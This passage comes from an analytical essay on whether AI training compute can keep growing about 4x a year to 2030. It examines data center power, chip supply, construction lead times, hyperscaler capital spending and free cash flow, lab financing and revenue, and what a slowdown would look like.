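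Epoch expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, two sites with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents each would bring the record back to its trend by early 2028. By the same arithmetic, one of them could do about 4.5e28 FLOP in six months, close to the path's value for 2029. These dates may slip. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin could do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, but Epoch now expects Microsoft to complete the site in the second quarter of 2028.

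Power at the largest site has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November was an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses. Its computing equipment can draw 1,037 MW, or about 1.2 GW with cooling. A single campus has therefore reached the low end of the 2024 range for 2030 at least four years early.

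Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site on Epoch AI's list, would draw about 2.7 GW with cooling when complete. Epoch found that the record sites due in 2028 would have only about half the power expected from the trend. Fitting a line to all the planned sites, including those, gives growth of 1.5x a year, but Epoch considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five projects. Even at that slower rate, the largest site would pass 5 GW around the end of 2029.

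Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for US data centers now looks too low. It projected about 30 GW for AI in 2030, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's tracker already counts 15.7 GW at 99 AI sites, before cooling, and misses many smaller sites. Most of the sites it follows are in the United States. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted over 23 GW of data center capacity under construction worldwide.

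One reason is that developers have found ways to get power without relying solely on the grid. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, whereas new power plants faced a five-year wait for a grid connection. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest new proposals still relied entirely on their own off-grid power, while more projects were combining on-site power with a grid connection.

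Local opposition could slow construction later in the decade. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Epoch lists planned sites only once construction has started, so work had already begun on the record sites due in 2028. New restrictions would probably have more effect on sites for 2029 and 2030, when the 4x path needs the most power.

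Developers can also build outside the United States. Epoch's 2024 estimate covered only the United States, which was another cautious assumption. North America's share of newly proposed power at giant sites fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute. A site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates could have the computing power of 2 million H100 chips by 2028.

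Training across distant sites has made less progress. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, but clusters can be close together. In June 2026 Epoch AI still described systems that join several campuses as uncommon and unproven at the largest scale. The top of the 2024 power range, 2e30 FLOP, depends on such systems. Developers have little need for them yet, because a single site can handle runs much larger than GPT-6 Astra's.

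Epoch's hardware assumptions have held up well. Epoch assumed that computing power per megawatt would improve 1.28x a year. Colossus 2 gets about 1.6 times as much from each megawatt as Colossus 1 did in 2024, an improvement of 1.3x a year. Epoch's assumptions about packaging, memory and chip speed implied that the computing power of chips sold would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year, and Josh You measured about 2.5x in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

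Epoch's most generous assumption was that one run could use about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the roughly 250,000 reported for GPT-6 Astra are just over 1% of that. Developers could raise this share, but if it stayed near 1%, a 2e29 FLOP run would require a world total of more than a billion H100-equivalents, not the 100 million Epoch assumed.

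## Can money and chip supply keep up?

A training run of 2e29 FLOP may be physically possible by 2030, but developers would have to start building the capacity years ahead, get enough chips and raise the money. In 2025 and 2026, analysts argued that construction times, chip supply and funding could each slow the growth of compute between about 2027 and 2030. Spending has so far grown faster than the argument about construction times implied. The arguments about chips and money look stronger, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute can't grow faster than the world's chip supply for more than a few years, and the largest cloud companies now invest more than their businesses bring in.

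### Construction times

Lead time is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and using the models trained on it. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, because larger projects depend on things that take longer to build.

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
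| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Long lead times slow growth because investors don't know what return they will get. The second phase of the Colossus data center needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost around $10 trillion. Nobody is likely to risk that much at once. Epoch expected investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then see what the new models earned before deciding on the next. Longer lead times delay each of these decisions.

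OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the amount was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch estimated that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. A rough calculation shows how a year per tenfold increase can add up to five. Each 2.2x step adds about a third of a year to the lead time, and OpenAI would need about five steps, each slower than the one before:

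0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 5 years

Epoch thought each tenfold increase might add only four months, in which case the same calculation gives less than two years. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take about two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and investors may find ways to predict returns without waiting for each new model.

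Spending has since accelerated. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic's spending has grown 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Both companies' spending is growing faster than the 2.2x a year that Epoch forecast before allowing for delays.

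The companies that build the data centers are also committing money before they see results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is more than four times its planned capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) for the year.

Construction delays can still slow spending. Microsoft's capital spending was about $5 billion below plan in the third quarter because other companies delivered data center capacity late. Lead times may also matter more later in the decade, when developers need new chip factories. A factory approved now would probably not reach full production before 2031.

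### The share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), they used about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year and Anthropic's was probably growing faster, while the world total tripled in 2025.

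In an example from Epoch, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute grows 4x a year while the world's total grows 3x, their share increases by a third each year, doubling in 2.5 years and reaching about 80% within five.

The room for growth shrinks faster if other developers expand too. Epoch's median estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. If the compute used by all five grew 4x a year while the world total tripled each year, they would be using every AI chip in the world by mid-2029.

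After that, developers could keep increasing training compute 4x a year only if the world's chip supply grew as fast. Epoch calculates that capital spending would have to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of today's world output. But spending may have to grow even faster. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, spending has to grow about 3x a year for the amount of computing power added to grow 4x, which would mean $27 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

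Supply is growing more slowly than in Epoch AI's example. The capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch estimates that it grew roughly 6x in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If additions keep growing 2.5x a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch estimates that the total grew 2.6x over the past year, already close to that rate. If the total grows 2.5x a year, two developers whose compute grows 4x a year would go from 20% of the world's compute to all of it in about three and a half years, instead of five and a half.

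Additions may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Epoch suggests that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, TPUs, doubled its shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The 2 million H100-equivalents it shipped in the third quarter equaled a tenth of all the AI computing power chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

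Developers also need these chips to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3–4x a year, while demand appears to be growing about 10x. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Developers therefore give up more revenue when they move chips into training.

### Funding

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their growth depends largely on how much cloud companies can invest. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure (capex) of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. Since 2023, capex had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, making free cash flow, the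 difference between the two, negative.

That forecast was right, at least for the four companies with results for the quarter. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports free cash flow of −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet, −$2.1 billion for Meta and $18.6 billion for Microsoft, for a combined total of about −$26 billion. On Epoch's trend, Oracle's capex had already overtaken its operating cash flow. According to figures in *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (中财网, 2026), capex rose 108% on the year while operating cash flow rose only 10.4%, so the gap was widening faster than the trend.

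Some of this was temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up a stock of chips to sell. The four companies still had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier.

Companies can keep investing with negative free cash flow if they spend their reserves, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five companies in Epoch's study were still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its working life. S&P Global Ratings expects a group of six large companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

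They will therefore need investors' support for several years, and investors have become more selective. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, their worst day ever (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Disappointing growth in Google's search business also contributed. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after it reported faster cloud growth.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan capital expenditure (capex) of $720–740 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, while 王 reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year and the share of capex spent on chips stays the same, the computing power added annually would grow about 1.9x in 2027 on Fitzgerald's figure and 2.4x on the figure 王 reports. Growth in chip supply could therefore fall well below 2.5x even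 if capex sets another record.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate this spending. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. In July, FactSet (2026) showed estimates of just over $900 billion for 2028, but companies now look likely to pass that level in 2027. FactSet also showed percentage growth peaking in 2026, which may still be right. Cloud companies' share of all corporate investment also can't rise indefinitely. Analysts cited by S&P Global (2026) expect the five largest to account for 52% of capex in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by 2028, up from 30% in 2025.

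Developers can also raise money from sources other than the large cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders put up nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. Anthropic announced the plan when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. About $15 billion pays for five data centers, and the other $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders.

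Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying, which made the loan much cheaper. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion. They also wait longer for repayment on the unprotected part, so the promise explains only some of the difference.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to limit growth in the near term, while The Information argues that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. Epoch's example shows that lenders will fund a developer well ahead of its revenue, but only 13% of the chip loan is backed solely by Anthropic and the value of the chips. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW in this way through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take up to $700 billion, and suppliers might not be willing or able to guarantee most of it.

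OpenAI reportedly plans to increase its compute spending more slowly. According to the industry blog SaaStr, the company projects that it will spend $121 billion on compute in 2028. That would mean growth of about 1.6x a year from $50 billion in 2026, compared with roughly 3x in 2026.

One forum analyst estimates that if expansion slows, the largest training runs would grow from 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026 to 2e28 in 2028 (3.9x a year), and then to 2.2e29 in 2031 (2.2x a year). The analyst assumes that a leading developer's capacity roughly triples to 10 GW during 2027 but takes three more years to reach 40 GW, and that its largest run uses a quarter to a third of that capacity.

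These are one person's guesses, and they depend on an outside estimate of the world's future chip supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a 1 GW data center at $38 billion, so 40 GW would cost a single developer about $1.5 trillion. Even with the slowdown, the largest run would pass 2e29 FLOP only about a year later than if training compute had kept growing 4x a year.

### Could AI pay for its own growth?

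The main argument against a slowdown is that AI companies' revenue is growing as fast as their costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, as You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number*. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion a year by the end of July, well above the nearly $40 billion a year it was spending on compute. (Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated compared with OpenAI's, because it includes the full price of sales through cloud platforms.)

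The two companies' revenue is about a seventh of what the four largest cloud companies plan to spend on capex in 2026. If revenue tripled every year and capex grew 70%, revenue would catch up around the end of 2029. If revenue only doubled each year, it would take about twelve years. Investors don't need revenue to match capex, since the equipment lasts for years and also serves other customers. But the case for continued investment depends heavily on revenue growing much faster than 2x a year.

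Demand for cloud computing looks strong for now. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew from a year earlier by 103% at Google Cloud, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon's AWS. Microsoft said demand still exceeded its supply.

There are weak signs that revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic is slowing. Their combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took around four months to double again, which was still faster than in 2025. You and Bye calculate that if this revenue kept tripling, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but the calculation means growth has to slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy.

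If AI did transform the economy, much larger investments could make sense. In an economic model called GATE, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, though Epoch calls this result dubious. Investors would have to either believe in the transformation before it happened or wait until AI had already made the economy much larger.

### What a slowdown would look like

A slowdown would probably begin when the leading developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips, so that their total compute grew only as fast as the supply. Training runs could still grow faster than the supply for a while if developers moved chips to training from experiments and from serving customers. In September 2025 Epoch thought this could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years, even if growth in total compute slowed.

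If capex then stopped growing, computing capacity would still increase for years, as data centers already under construction opened and chips improved. Suppose yearly additions had been growing 2.5x a year when capex went flat, and each dollar kept buying 1.35 times as much computing power as the year before. If we ignore the few old chips that owners would retire, total capacity would grow 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third, with growth gradually slowing toward 1.35x a year. After five years, capacity would be about nine times what it was at the start. Growth of 2.5x a year would have made it about 100 times as large, and 4x a year about 1,000 times.

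Investment could also fall, as it often does after a boom. In the same example, if capex halved and stayed at the lower level, total capacity would still grow about 1.4x in the first year.

Improvements in price-performance might also speed up or slow down. Nvidia's profit margins are high, and weaker demand could force it to cut prices, which would bring a one-time gain. But chipmakers fund research from their sales, so a long period of flat spending could slow the development of better chips. Flat spending would also leave developers with less compute for experiments, which Epoch expects would make better training algorithms harder to find.
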